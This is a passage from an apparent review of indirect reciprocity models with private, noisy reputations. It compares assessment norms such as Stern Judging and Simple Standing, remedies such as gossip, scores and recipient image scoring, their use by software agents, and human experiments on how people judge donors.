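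Reputations are more uneven under Simple Standing. About 96% of agents are regarded as good by 98% of the population. Another 2% or so are regarded as good by only about 4%. These agents, like C, privately misjudged somebody, refused, and so looked like defectors. A further 2% refused an agent from this second group, and about 94% of observers regard them as good. Most observers recognise these refusals as justified because they already agree that the recipient is bad.

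The 4% disagreement rate is also close to the minimum. Two observers that each err 2% of the time will give different verdicts on 3.9% of acts even if they agree about every recipient. So under Simple Standing, almost all disagreement comes from new mistakes rather than earlier disagreements about recipients.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to how each rule judges helping. Under Simple Standing, every act of help restores agreement about the donor, whatever observers thought of the recipient. Under Stern Judging, observers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. The three other second-order rules whose judgments of both helping and refusing depend on the recipient's reputation have the same problem and, like Stern Judging, leave every agent with a goodness of one half.

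### Which norms remain stable

Theorists disagreed for some years about whether any norm could keep cooperation stable under these conditions. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight and found that most, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, become unstable once agents make perception errors. Even when one of the eight evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

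The eight rules do not all fail for the same reason or to the same degree. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) found in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* that the rules recover from a single disagreement at different speeds. In their analysis, the key factor is how a rule judges a good donor that helps a bad recipient. Simple Standing and Stern Judging also differ on this judgment in the example of A and B.

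In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) searched all possible moral rules, excluding higher-order ones, for evolutionarily stable strategies under private assessment. They found many when nobody made errors, but none when there were errors.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's follow-up, reached a more positive result. It tested whether a few users of one of the 16 second-order assessment rules could invade a population using another, assuming that every agent is a discriminator acting on its own opinions. Only Simple Standing, Shunning, and the rule of judging everyone bad could resist all 15 others.

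The rule that calls everyone bad is stable at any benefit and any error rate, but its followers rarely help. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range, and its followers help at a rate roughly equal to the error rate. So Simple Standing is the only one of the three that supports much cooperation. When the error rate μ is small, its followers help about 1 − 2μ of the time, or 96% when μ is 2%.

Stern Judging failed at every benefit and every error rate because its users cannot tell one another apart from defectors, who refuse to help anyone. Any given observer considers half of a defector's recipients good and half bad, so it judges half of the refusals bad and the other half justified. The defector therefore ends up with a goodness of one half, like everyone else, and saves *c* each time it refuses.

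With 10% assessment errors, Simple Standing was stable when *b*/*c* was between 1.92 and 4.38. Agents using Image Scoring could invade below that range, and agents that try to call everyone good could invade above it.

Simple Standing failed in the 2018 simulations, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the different result to different criteria. They asked whether a rare newcomer earns more than the residents in a very large population. Hilbe and colleagues studied the probability that a newcomer's strategy takes over a population where chance also affects the outcome, so a norm can pass only one of the two tests. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's positive result also depends on holding the action rule fixed, which excludes newcomers who help everyone or nobody.

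### Measuring agreement

Murase and Hilbe brought most of these models into one framework based on how much agents' opinions agree. They show that two numbers from the image matrix are enough to test whether conditional help is stable. The first, *h*, is the average share of opinions that are good. The second, *hG*, is the chance that one agent regards a third party as good given that another agent does.

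*hG* equals *h* if agents' opinions are independent and 1 if everyone shares a record. All the other models fall in between. Image Scoring and Stern Judging show why both numbers are necessary. With a 2% error rate and everyone observing, *h* is 0.5 under both rules, but *hG* is 0.96 under Image Scoring, where observers agree about which half is good, and 0.5 under Stern Judging, where they do not.

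Both numbers are easy to estimate without knowing how the opinions arose. In a large population, *h* is the average goodness, and *hG* is the average of squared goodness divided by the average goodness.

The value of *hG* depends on both the norm and which agents see each act. Murase and Hilbe compare four arrangements. In the "solitary observation" model, a single random agent judges each act, so opinions are independent. In the "simultaneous observation" model, each agent sees each act with a fixed probability. The other two are a shared record and a model with gossip, where *hG* rises as agents copy one another's opinions.

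### Why independent opinions rule out a stable norm

Murase and Hilbe proved that when opinions are independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. They consider a population in which everyone follows the same norm except for one deviant, which may use any strategy.

The deviant may decide whether to help based on its opinion of the recipient, but that opinion is unrelated to any given observer's opinion of the same recipient. The deviant therefore looks to observers like an agent that helps at random, and only its overall rate of helping, *p*, affects its reputation.

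Each time the deviant helps instead of refusing, its chance of a good reputation changes by a fixed average amount. Call this amount *G*. With probability *h* the observer regards the recipient as good, and with probability 1 − *h* as bad, so

*G* = *h* × *g*(good) + (1 − *h*) × *g*(bad).

As before, *g* is the reputational gain from helping instead of refusing. It has one value for observers that regard the recipient as good and another for those that regard it as bad.

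If the residents are discriminators, they help the deviant as often as they regard it as good. The deviant's payoff is then (*bG* − *c*)*p* plus a constant. This is linear in *p*, so the deviant does best by helping everyone if *bG* is greater than *c*, and by helping nobody if *bG* is smaller. A discriminator helps some recipients and refuses others, so one of the two extremes earns more than it does.

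The only exception is a norm for which *bG* equals *c* exactly, as under Generous Scoring, and there deviants can still spread by chance.

The table gives the best reply to each of the four rules when opinions are independent, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and μ = 2%.

| Residents' assessment rule | *h* | Expected return on helping, *bG* | Deviant's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 2.88 | Help everyone |
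| Simple Standing | 0.875 | 2.52 | Help everyone |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 0 | Help nobody |
| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.06 | Help nobody |

Under Simple Standing, for instance, the residents help 87.5% of the agents they meet. A deviant that helps every agent it meets loses an extra 0.125 per turn as donor, but it receives help 98% of the time instead of 87.5% and so gains an extra 0.315 per turn as recipient.

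Murase and Hilbe checked the linear relationship by simulation. For each of the four rules, they simulated a group of 99 residents who followed the rule and one deviant. Some deviants helped at a fixed rate, and others used second-order strategies of their own. In every case, how often the residents helped the deviant depended only on how often the deviant helped them.

They explain the result with three agents. Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie may one day be Alice's donor, so his opinion of Bob determines how Alice's action affects her future. Alice would like to help Bob if Charlie regards him as good and refuse if Charlie regards him as bad. But she knows only her own opinion of Bob, and if opinions are independent, she can't infer Charlie's from it, so she has no reason to base her choice on it. She should therefore help everyone if helping leaves her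 better off on average, and nobody if it doesn't.

The problem remains when deviants are common. Suppose they help at random, at the same overall rate as the residents. When opinions are independent, observers cannot distinguish these random helpers from discriminators, because a discriminator's refusals also look random to them. The two types earn the same payoff in any proportion, so nothing stops the random helpers from increasing by chance. This argument requires only that opinions be independent, so it also applies to third-order rules and to reputations with more than two levels. A finer rating scale alone therefore cannot solve the problem.

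### When opinions partly agree

If Alice's opinion does carry information about Charlie's, she can use it. Let *hB* be the chance that Charlie regards Bob as good when Alice regards him as bad. This equals *h*(1 − *hG*)/(1 − *h*). Conditional help is the best action rule when two conditions hold.

Helping must pay when Alice regards Bob as good:

*b* × [*hG* × *g*(good) + (1 − *hG*) × *g*(bad)] > *c*

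Helping must not pay when she regards him as bad:

*b* × [*hB* × *g*(good) + (1 − *hB*) × *g*(bad)] < *c*

If opinions are independent, *hG* and *hB* both equal *h*. The two expressions on the left are then identical, so one cannot be above *c* while the other is below it, which gives the impossibility result again. If everyone shares a record, *hG* is 1 and *hB* is 0, and the conditions reduce to the test for second-order norms from Glynatsi and colleagues.

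#### Stern Judging

When everyone sees every act, Stern Judging still leaves *h* and *hG* at 0.5, so *hB* is 0.5 too. With 2% errors, the gain in reputation from helping, *g*, is 0.96 if Charlie regards Bob as good and −0.96 if he regards Bob as bad. These are equally likely whatever Alice thinks of Bob, so her expected gain is zero. Since she loses *c* by helping, refusing everyone is the best reply at any *b*/*c*.

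If agreement from some other source raises *hG* above 0.5, Stern Judging is stable when *b*/*c* is greater than 1/[(2*hG* − 1)(1 − 2μ)]. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and 2% errors, *hG* has to be above about 0.67. At that value agents would still help only about 60% of the time, so high cooperation requires a much higher *hG* than stability does. There is no upper limit on *b*/*c*, because unconditional helpers never do better than discriminators under this rule.

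#### Simple Standing

Under Simple Standing with 2% errors and everyone watching, *h* is about 0.96 and *hG* is about 0.98, so if Alice regards Bob as good, Charlie almost certainly does too. Helping Bob then raises Alice's chance of a good reputation by about 0.94, which makes helping worthwhile if *b*/*c* is above about 1.06.

The difficulty arises when Alice regards Bob as bad, which has two main causes that are about equally likely. Alice may have misjudged Bob, whom almost everyone else regards as good. Or Bob may have misjudged someone and refused to help them, so almost everyone regards him as bad. So although agents agree on 96% of the population, when a donor regards a recipient as bad, there is only about an even chance that an observer agrees.

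Alice loses her good reputation with Charlie only if she refuses to help Bob when Charlie regards Bob as good. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good reputation by about one half on average, so she does better by helping everyone whenever *b* is more than roughly twice *c*. Conditional help is stable only for *b*/*c* between about 1.06 and roughly 2, and the range approaches 1 to 2 as errors become very rare. Better accuracy does not remove the upper limit, because the two reasons for a bad opinion become rare together.

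With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Simple Standing is outside the range. It would need *hG* above about 0.99 to be stable, compared with 0.67 for Stern Judging. Simple Standing produces a lot of agreement by itself, but when the benefit is large, it needs nearly perfect agreement to deter unconditional helpers. Stern Judging needs much less agreement but produces none by itself.

Murase and Hilbe's upper limit is also lower than the one in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's follow-up, because the two analyses consider different deviants. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's most generous deviants try to call everyone good but still make assessment errors. At an error rate of 10%, they refuse to help one recipient in ten, often one whom everyone else considers good. A deviant that helps without consulting any opinion avoids the loss from these refusals, so it can invade at a lower benefit. With 10% errors, Murase and Hilbe's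 conditions put the upper limit at about 2.2 instead of 4.38. Users of Image Scoring set the lower limit at 1.92, so only a narrow range of benefits, from 1.92 to about 2.2, satisfies both limits.

#### Rules in between

Murase and Hilbe also simulated rules between the two, under which an observer approves of help for a bad recipient only some of the time. When observers approved about half the time, agents helped about 90% of the time and conditional help was stable over a wide range of *b*/*c*. Observers came back into agreement often enough to keep disagreements from accumulating, while agents who helped everyone still lost their good reputation some of the time.

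As agents became less likely to observe each act, the stable range narrowed, and it disappeared as the model approached one observer per act. A rule that tolerates some disagreement therefore still needs agents to observe the same acts, or to have another way to align their opinions, such as gossip.

### What the proofs leave open

Murase and Hilbe's conditions for correlated opinions cover only deviants that act differently but judge as everyone else does. They note that a deviant might also invade with an assessment rule that brings its opinions closer to other agents'. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki allowed for different assessment rules but kept the action rule fixed. Neither analysis tests deviants that change both rules at once when opinions are correlated, so a norm that satisfies the conditions on *hG* may still be vulnerable.

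The analyses also consider at most two strategies at a time, which affects how to interpret the upper limit on Simple Standing. Above that limit, the invaders are unconditional helpers, so the invasion does not itself reduce cooperation. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations, unconditional helpers earned more than followers of Simple Standing while helpers were rare, but less once they were common, so the two types could coexist. Earlier studies found that such a mixture can resist unconditional defectors.

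It is unknown whether Simple Standing can resist a wider set of strategies. In the simulations with a single observer per act, agents that helped at random 87.5% of the time earned exactly as much as Simple Standing followers and could spread by chance. When everyone observed every act, agents that helped at random 96% of the time, the same rate as the Simple Standing followers, earned less than the followers did. Murase and Hilbe have no general result for a population that already contains both discriminators and unconditional helpers.

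The calculations also use long-run averages, so they do not describe a population whose members leave after a few encounters, before disagreement has built up. They assume a very large population. Murase and Hilbe suggest that opinions align more easily in small groups and that this may limit how large a cooperative group can become, but they did not model that limit. They also leave open how norms and ways of aligning opinions would develop together, particularly if agents have to spend resources to keep their opinions in agreement.

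## Simulations of ways to keep private opinions in agreement

Private judgement can support cooperation if something brings opinions back into agreement after a mistake, or if a single mistaken judgement has little effect on how anyone behaves. Theorists have simulated both kinds of remedy, the most familiar of which is gossip.

### Gossip

When agents gossip, they sometimes replace their own opinion of a third party with somebody else's. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, studied one version in which agents copy opinions from randomly chosen peers and another in which they consult a single common source. The two are mathematically equivalent, so any amount of peer gossip has the same effect as a particular probability of consulting the common source.

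In the peer version of Murase and Hilbe's model, all pairs of agents play the donation game, and each observer forms its opinion of every other agent from one randomly chosen game. Observers mostly see different games, so their opinions are initially independent. The agents then copy opinions from one another for a set time before they play again. With unlimited gossip, they would end up with a shared record.

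A short calculation gives the minimum amount of gossip for Stern Judging. Let *s* be the share of disagreements that survives the gossip. Two observers disagree about an agent with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*) before gossiping, where *h* is the share of good opinions, and with probability *D* = 2*sh*(1 − *h*) afterwards. An observer using Stern Judging approves of a discriminator whenever the two agree about the recipient, so

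*h* = (1 − μ) − (1 − 2μ)*D*.

The chance that a second agent shares a good opinion, *hG*, is 1 − *s*(1 − *h*). As before, Stern Judging is stable if *b*/*c* is greater than 1/[(2*hG* − 1)(1 − 2μ)]. Two agents are certain to agree if they both adopt the common source's opinion. If each does so with probability *Q*, then *s* is 1 − *Q*². The values in the table come from these formulas, with 2% assessment errors.

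| Chance of adopting the source's opinion | Equivalent number of times each opinion is copied from a peer, in a group of 100 | How often agents help | Stern Judging is stable if *b*/*c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | Never stable |
| 25% | 3 | 53% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 14 | 65% | 2.2 |
| 75% | 41 | 91% | 1.13 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 98% | 1.04 |

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the minimum is a 42% chance of consulting the source, or about ten peer copies of each opinion. At that minimum, agents would help only 60% of the time. To help 90% of the time, they must consult the source about 73% of the time.

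Agents cooperate more under Simple Standing at the same level of gossip. When they consult the source 42% of the time, they help about 93% of the time. But agents that help everyone can still invade, and discriminators do better than these agents only once the chance of consulting the source reaches about 80%.

Peer gossip also takes more work in large populations. The ten copies needed among 100 agents become nearly 1,000 among 10,000, whereas the 42% for a common source does not change. In a large network of software agents, consulting a registry would therefore be much easier than passing opinions from agent to agent.

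These results assume honest gossip. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that random errors in transmission reduce gossip's benefits, but that a bias towards good reports can stabilise cooperation under every norm they studied. Under Stern Judging, a strong bias towards bad reports can too. A shared bias may help by pushing agents towards the same opinion, even if that opinion is less accurate. In a separate simulation described by Stanford University (2024), agents used six strategies for exchanging gossip with their neighbours, and cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* likewise points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it carries real information. An agent that benefits from a rival's bad reputation has a reason to spread inaccurate gossip.

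### Scores instead of two labels

An observer can also reduce the effect of a mistake without hearing from anyone else. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each observer keeps a whole-number score for every other agent. The observer adds one point for each act that is good under its assessment rule and subtracts one for each act that is bad. It treats an agent as good if the agent's score is at or above a threshold. In one setting, the scores run from −5 to 5 and the threshold is 0.

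If an observer gives A a score of 3 and sees A help B, whom the observer considers bad, Stern Judging lowers A's score to 2. That score still counts as good, so the disagreement about B doesn't immediately change how the observer treats A. With only two labels, good and bad, A would have become bad and the observer would have refused to help it.

Schmid and colleagues simulated the leading eight norms in populations that also contained unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Each agent saw an act with a fixed probability and sometimes mistook help for refusal, or the reverse. Using scores made agents' opinions more accurate under all eight norms. Under four of them, cooperation rates were well above 75% even when observers misperceived 10% of acts. Agents using Standing (L1) or Staying (L7) were the best at recognising both defectors and agents who followed the same norm as they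 did.

Norms L3 to L6, which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging, are particularly poor at identifying defectors when there are only two labels, good and bad. All four let a bad donor become good by refusing to help a bad recipient, so a defector can regain its reputation without helping anyone. On a finer scale, one such refusal raises the donor's score by only one point, and these norms identify defectors much better.

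The paper also examines how a population recovers from a single disagreement if its members make no further mistakes. For each of the eight norms, agents using scores are more likely to return to agreement than agents using two labels, and do so in fewer steps on average. Their recovery time grows in proportion to the population size *N*, whereas with two labels it can grow as *N* log *N*.

Everyone in these simulations uses the same scale and threshold. Software agents could agree on both in advance, but a selfish agent could then work out how often it can refuse to help and still usually be rated good. Suppose everyone else is good and nobody makes errors. An agent that helps a random 60% of recipients would gain points more often than it loses them, and on the −5 to 5 scale it would be rated good about 92% of the time. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, it would earn about 2.17 for each pair of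 turns as donor and recipient, compared with 2 for an agent that always helps the good. Testing only against rivals that always help or always refuse would not reveal this weakness.

### Generosity

Another possible remedy comes from two-person games, where players who occasionally forgive a defection can stop a mistake from causing endless retaliation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* added two forms of forgiveness to the leading eight. Under assessment generosity, an observer that would normally give a bad reputation sometimes gives a good one. Under action generosity, a donor that would normally refuse sometimes helps.

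The table shows the results for a population of 90, divided equally among followers of L1, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Observers misperceived 5% of acts, and assessment generosity, when included, also had a probability of 5%. Each simulation ran for two million rounds.

| Version of L1 | L1 followers regard one another as bad | L1 followers regard defectors as good |
|---|---|---|
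| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity made both kinds of mistake more common. An agent that generously calls a defector good will help it and, worse, will then condemn other L1 followers that refuse to help it. Even without perception errors, generosity alone led L1 followers to regard one another as bad 4.1% of the time. Generosity had the same effect under all the other leading eight norms, and defectors could invade.

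Action generosity helped only slightly, because it changed what donors did but not whom they considered good. It increased cooperation in a few cases but never produced full cooperation in a noisy environment.

These results don't necessarily contradict Murase and Hilbe's finding that observers do well when they approve of about half of all help for bad recipients. Those observers were lenient only about such help, which is usually an honest disagreement or an act of kindness. Assessment generosity forgave every condemned act with the same probability, including refusing to help a good recipient, which is how observers recognise defectors.

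In the simulations, each observer decided independently and at random whether to forgive an act, so some observers forgave acts that others condemned. The paper suggests that observers across the population would have to coordinate their forgiveness to avoid this. Software agents that read the same log could do so by deriving the random choice from each transaction's identifier, so that they all forgive the same acts. The simulations did not test this method.

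### Looking twice and forgiving once

Observers can forgive more selectively if they look at several acts by the same donor. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), an observer judges *M* acts separately and regards the donor as good if at least a share *q* of them were good. In the simplest tolerant version, which the paper calls "look twice, forgive once", the observer looks at two acts and requires at least one to be good.

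Michel-Mata and colleagues let these discriminators compete with unconditional helpers and defectors, and agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. With *b*/*c* = 5 and error rates of 2% for both actions and assessments, "look twice, forgive once" was stable under Image Scoring and under Stern Judging with private opinions, with cooperation rates above 99.8% in both cases.

Under Image Scoring, if everyone is a discriminator and observers judge a single act, about 34% of opinions are good. If observers look at two acts and require only one to be good, the share rises to 99.8%. Donors then also decide to help 99.8% of the time, although 2% of their attempts fail. If observers require both acts to be good, the share of good opinions falls below 0.1%, because looking twice doubles the opportunities to see an isolated refusal.

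Under Stern Judging, tolerance gradually increases agreement. Suppose agents begin with random opinions and make no errors. An observer has an even chance of approving of any act it sees, so it regards a donor as good with probability 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%. Two agents now agree about a recipient 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The share of good opinions rises to 86% at the next assessment and 94% at the one after. As opinions improve, observers also more easily recognise a defector's refusals as unjustified.

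The process needs enough discriminators to start. In a population made up mostly of defectors, some defectors look good by chance and receive help that they never return, so a rare agent that looks twice and forgives once cannot invade. As with scores, considering only unconditional rivals also makes discriminators seem more secure than they are. Under Image Scoring with the paper's parameters, an agent that helps a random 93% of recipients is good in about 98.9% of opinions. By refusing the rest, it saves about 0.07*c* per turn as donor and loses only about 0.05*c* in help. Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that such random helpers can invade a pure population of tolerant discriminators. A mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can keep them out.

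More information does not easily solve the problem, because agents may not choose to use it. When the simulated agents could look at as many acts as they liked without any penalty, they usually settled on the smallest number above one. Agents that look at more acts judge more accurately and so give more good reputations, which lets agents that look at fewer refuse to help now and then without being condemned for it. Larger numbers evolved only when errors were very frequent or the benefit of help was very high.

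Plotkin, a co-author of the paper, told Penn Today that the rule creates enough consensus even when people in a society judge by different norms. That is useful for agents from different developers, which may not share an assessment rule.

### Judging the recipient as well as the donor

Under all the remedies so far, a recipient's reputation stays the same whether a donor helps it or refuses. But the donor's choice shows what it thinks of the recipient, so an observer can learn the donor's opinion without exchanging messages.

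Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues (2026) built a model around this idea in *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*. According to Kobe University, observers in the model update their private opinions of both the donor and the recipient after each encounter. One particularly effective rule for judging recipients was "recipient image scoring", in which an observer marks the recipient as good if it receives help and bad if it does not.

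In the earlier case, C alone has mistakenly marked B as bad, and A helps B. When observers judge only donors, Stern Judging leaves C in disagreement with the others about both B and A. With recipient image scoring, C marks B as good because B received help, so C disagrees with the others only about A. That disagreement ends when A next acts as donor to an agent that C and the others agree about.

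This small change is enough to stop disagreements from accumulating. Suppose everyone sees every act, judges donors by Stern Judging and recipients by recipient image scoring, and makes an independent error in 2% of each kind of assessment. Let *d* be the chance that two observers disagree about an agent, and *x* the chance that exactly one of them errs, which is 3.9%. After each encounter, they disagree about the donor with probability *d*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *d*)*x*, as before, but about the recipient only with probability *x*. Agents are donors and recipients equally often, so *d* settles where

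2*d* = *d*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *d*)*x* + *x*, which gives *d* = 2*x*/(1 + 2*x*).

That is about 7%, compared with 50% when observers judge only donors. The share of good opinions rises from 50% to about 89%. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a discriminator earns about 1.79 for each pair of turns as donor and recipient, an unconditional helper about 1.59 and an unconditional defector about 0.41. An agent that helps at random earns between about 0.41 and 1.59, so occasional refusals, which raise an agent's payoff when observers are tolerant, do not raise it here.

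#### The search over a million norms

Tham and colleagues also used the supercomputer Fugaku to search more widely for stable norms, testing over a million combinations of rules for acting, judging donors and judging recipients. There would be 1,048,576 combinations if observers could judge recipients on the same three inputs as donors (16 action rules × 256 donor rules × 256 recipient rules). Only 61 of the norms tested were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 updated the recipient's reputation in some way.

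The result is strong evidence that judging recipients matters when opinions are private, but the vast majority of norms in the search failed, so not every rule for judging recipients works. Updating opinions of recipients is also no substitute for seeing the same events, because Murase and Hilbe's proof that no cooperative norm is stable when opinions are independent also covers norms that update recipients. If only one agent sees each encounter, no other agent can use the donor's choice to correct an opinion.

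Earlier work also found drawbacks to updating recipients' reputations. Murase and Hilbe's 2023 analysis of a shared record showed that these updates can help a population recover from errors faster, but that norms which correct errors quickly need a larger benefit to be stable. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) describes a related trade-off, in which forgiving rules for recipients increase cooperation but make it more vulnerable to defectors, and unforgiving rules do the reverse.

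#### How the rule can spread exclusion

Recipient image scoring can also harm an agent that has done nothing wrong. If C wrongly believes that B is bad and refuses to help it, everyone who sees the refusal marks B as bad too. Other donors then refuse B, and each refusal appears to confirm its bad reputation. B can recover by helping a good recipient, but if it rarely gets the chance to donate, others may refuse to help it for a long time.

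Tham warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion or bullying, a concern that Nautilus' *How We Decide Who Deserves Our Help* (2026) also reports. She adds that whether people form reputations this way is still an empirical question. Murase and Hilbe (2023) mention experimental evidence that people sympathise with a defector's victims, which would point towards giving a refused recipient a better reputation, not a worse one.

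Operators of software agents could also abuse the rule deliberately. An operator could use a disposable account to publicly refuse to help a competitor's agent, and both would lose their good reputations. Accomplices could also help one another to improve their reputations, and as a group they would lose nothing overall because the benefit *b* stays among them. A network that uses the rule therefore needs some way to stop one operator from creating many identities.

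### Adding personal experience

An agent that has dealt with a recipient before has evidence about it that does not depend on others' reports. *Reputation or personal experience?* describes simulations in which donors combine this evidence with reputation. Under the most successful strategy, "tolerant integrated reciprocity", a donor refuses to help only if the recipient has defected against it and also has a bad reputation.

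The benefit comes from requiring two negative signals. If each signal is wrongly negative for a cooperative agent 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. The simulations covered many social norms and included errors in both behaviour and assessment. Tolerant integrated reciprocity sustained cooperation under more norms than strategies that relied on reputation alone, and the difference grew with the error rate. It did especially well under a norm called Standing, where cooperation stayed high despite substantial errors of both kinds.

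*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a population divided into neighbourhoods. Agents remember how their neighbours last behaved, but know strangers only by a public reputation. Image Scoring updates a donor's reputation after each act, whether towards a neighbour or a stranger. Agents who copy a neighbour's last local action and help strangers only if they have good reputations can resist both unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. This requires small neighbourhoods and a suitable balance between local and global encounters.

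So repeated dealings can stabilise Image Scoring, a simple assessment rule that fails among strangers. When a neighbour's behaviour and reputation conflict, the strategies that produce the most cooperation ignore whichever is unfavourable, and forgiving bad behaviour in the neighbourhood tends to matter more than forgiving a bad reputation. However, the model assumes that everyone agrees on reputations, so it does not show that personal experience can bring private opinions into agreement. Both models are also of little use to an agent that meets each partner only once.

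### Letting every norm compete

Most of these simulations test one norm against agents that always help or always refuse. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) instead lets all third-order norms compete under private assessment. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" does not change how a norm works, so the 4,096 norms reduce to 2,080 distinct ones. Murase and Hilbe ran about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer, each with 50 agents and a million donation games, to work out how often each norm would replace every other norm.

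The first simulations were contests between a single norm, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. To do well, a norm had to be generous enough for its followers to cooperate despite errors and strict enough to keep the other two strategies out. No second-order norm met both requirements. Followers of Simple Standing cooperated with one another but could hardly ever invade a population of defectors. Once they were common, the strategy of each new unconditional helper replaced theirs about one time in 50, roughly the rate expected from chance alone. Stern Judging did poorly on both requirements. Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying, which also consider the donor's own reputation, did well on both.

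Cooperation was hard to maintain when all 2,080 norms competed in one well-mixed population, where any agent could meet any other, but it evolved reliably in populations divided into groups. The most successful norm was Standing (L1), which approves of all help.

Stern Judging won in Pacheco and colleagues' simulations of rival tribes, but everyone in a tribe shared the same opinion of each member. When agents judge privately, Standing's approval of all help becomes an advantage because it helps keep observers in agreement. Both norms excuse a good donor who refuses to help a defector.

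The search shows that success against two unconditional strategies is weak evidence that a norm will survive among many others. This applies to the remedies above that were tested against only those two. The search does not rule out cooperation in a large, well-mixed population, because it did not include finer scores, several observations or recipient updates.

### What software agents could implement

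The table compares what each remedy needs and how somebody could abuse it. The last column applies the simulated rules to software agents.

| Remedy | Information needed | Tolerance of error | Opening for false reports or manipulation | What a software agent could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip between peers | Many other agents' opinions | Good if messages are accurate; random noise weakens it | High: agents can copy and spread a lie | Messages |
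| Common source | One source's opinions | Good if agents consult it often | High if the source is dishonest or compromised | Messages to a registry |
| Finer scores | A longer history of each donor | Over 75% cooperation at 10% noise for four norms | Low for lies, but good acts can hide refusals | Memory or a shared log |
| Assessment generosity | Nothing extra | Poor: it adds disagreement | Helps defectors without any lie | Memory |
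| Action generosity | Nothing extra | Slight gain in a few cases | Defectors receive some free help | Memory |
| Look twice, forgive once | Two acts by each donor | Over 99.8% cooperation at 2% error rates | One staged good act can offset a refusal | Shared log or memory |
| Recipient image scoring | Encounters that several agents see | About 89% good opinions with Stern Judging at 2% errors | Sham help between accomplices; refusals that smear a rival | Shared log |
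| Experience plus reputation | Earlier dealings with the recipient | Robust to both kinds of error with Standing | A defector can treat chosen partners well | Memory, plus a log or messages |

An agent with access to a shared log could use finer scores, look at two acts, or judge recipients without asking anyone for an opinion, because these three remedies require only a record of who helped whom and the agent's own stored opinions. If every agent applied the same deterministic rule to the same complete log from the same starting point, they would reach identical opinions, and the results for a shared record would apply. Private disagreement remains a problem when agents use different rules, see different parts of the log, or interpret an entry differently, such as whether a late or incomplete service counts as help.

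Without a log, agents depend on messages or their own memory. Messages spread information more widely, but they also let dishonest agents damage others directly. Memory is harder to falsify, but it is useful mainly among agents that meet repeatedly. Tham and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms may have evolved together, each removing some of the disagreement. For instance, an agent could judge strangers by scores from a log and give more weight to its own experience with regular partners, although none of these studies tested that combination.

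## Experiments on how people judge those who refuse to help defectors

In the simulations, the modeller chooses the assessment rule, but people already have their own. Language models may pick up these rules from the human-written text they learn from. People will also judge agents directly, for instance when an agent turns down a request from a firm with a bad record. If people think less of an agent for a justified refusal, its operator has a reason to make it help defectors, even if refusing is better in theory.

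Researchers have studied how people judge donors with laboratory games, in which participants choose whom to help with real money at stake, and with vignettes, in which participants read about a donor's choice and rate the donor. The results bear on three habits, any of which a person could have without the others: looking at the context of a donor's choice, excusing a refusal once the context is known, and condemning help for a defector.

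Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first such game with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could pay 2 Swiss francs to give the recipient 4. In each of six rounds, every student played both roles under a pseudonym, and donors saw all the recipient's past choices as a donor. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. So people reward helpfulness, but the game could not show which assessment rule they used, because Image Scoring and Simple Standing both favour recipients who usually help.

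Donors in that game may also have been protecting their own reputations. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives by hiding the scores of half the players at any time. Donors with hidden scores could gain nothing by helping, yet they helped 37% of the recipients whose scores they could see, and favoured those with higher scores. Donors with visible scores helped 74%.

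### Whether people look at the context

Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, let donors decide how much to find out. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, and a donor could give up 200 points so that the recipient gained 250. Each donor saw the recipient's three latest choices. In the earlier example, C would see that A had refused somebody before deciding whether to help A. With one click, C could also see the three choices by B that A had seen at the time. This context was free in six groups, cost 5 points in another six, and was unavailable in the other four.

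Participants mostly looked up the reasons for refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of lookups when context was free and 87.5% when it cost 5 points. These shares, combined with the number of decisions in the paper's regressions, imply that donors looked up context for a little over half of their decisions when it was free but only about one in nine when it cost 5 points, even though that was a fortieth of what they gave up by helping. They looked most often when the recipient's record was mixed, which suggests that they used context to decide close cases.

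In *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers*, Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) also let participants buy context for a small price, in a similar game with 140 people. Among those whose choices fitted a recognisable strategy, a quarter considered context when deciding whom to help, while 45% to 50% considered only how often the recipient had helped. The rest always helped, never helped, or helped only when they needed to improve their own record.

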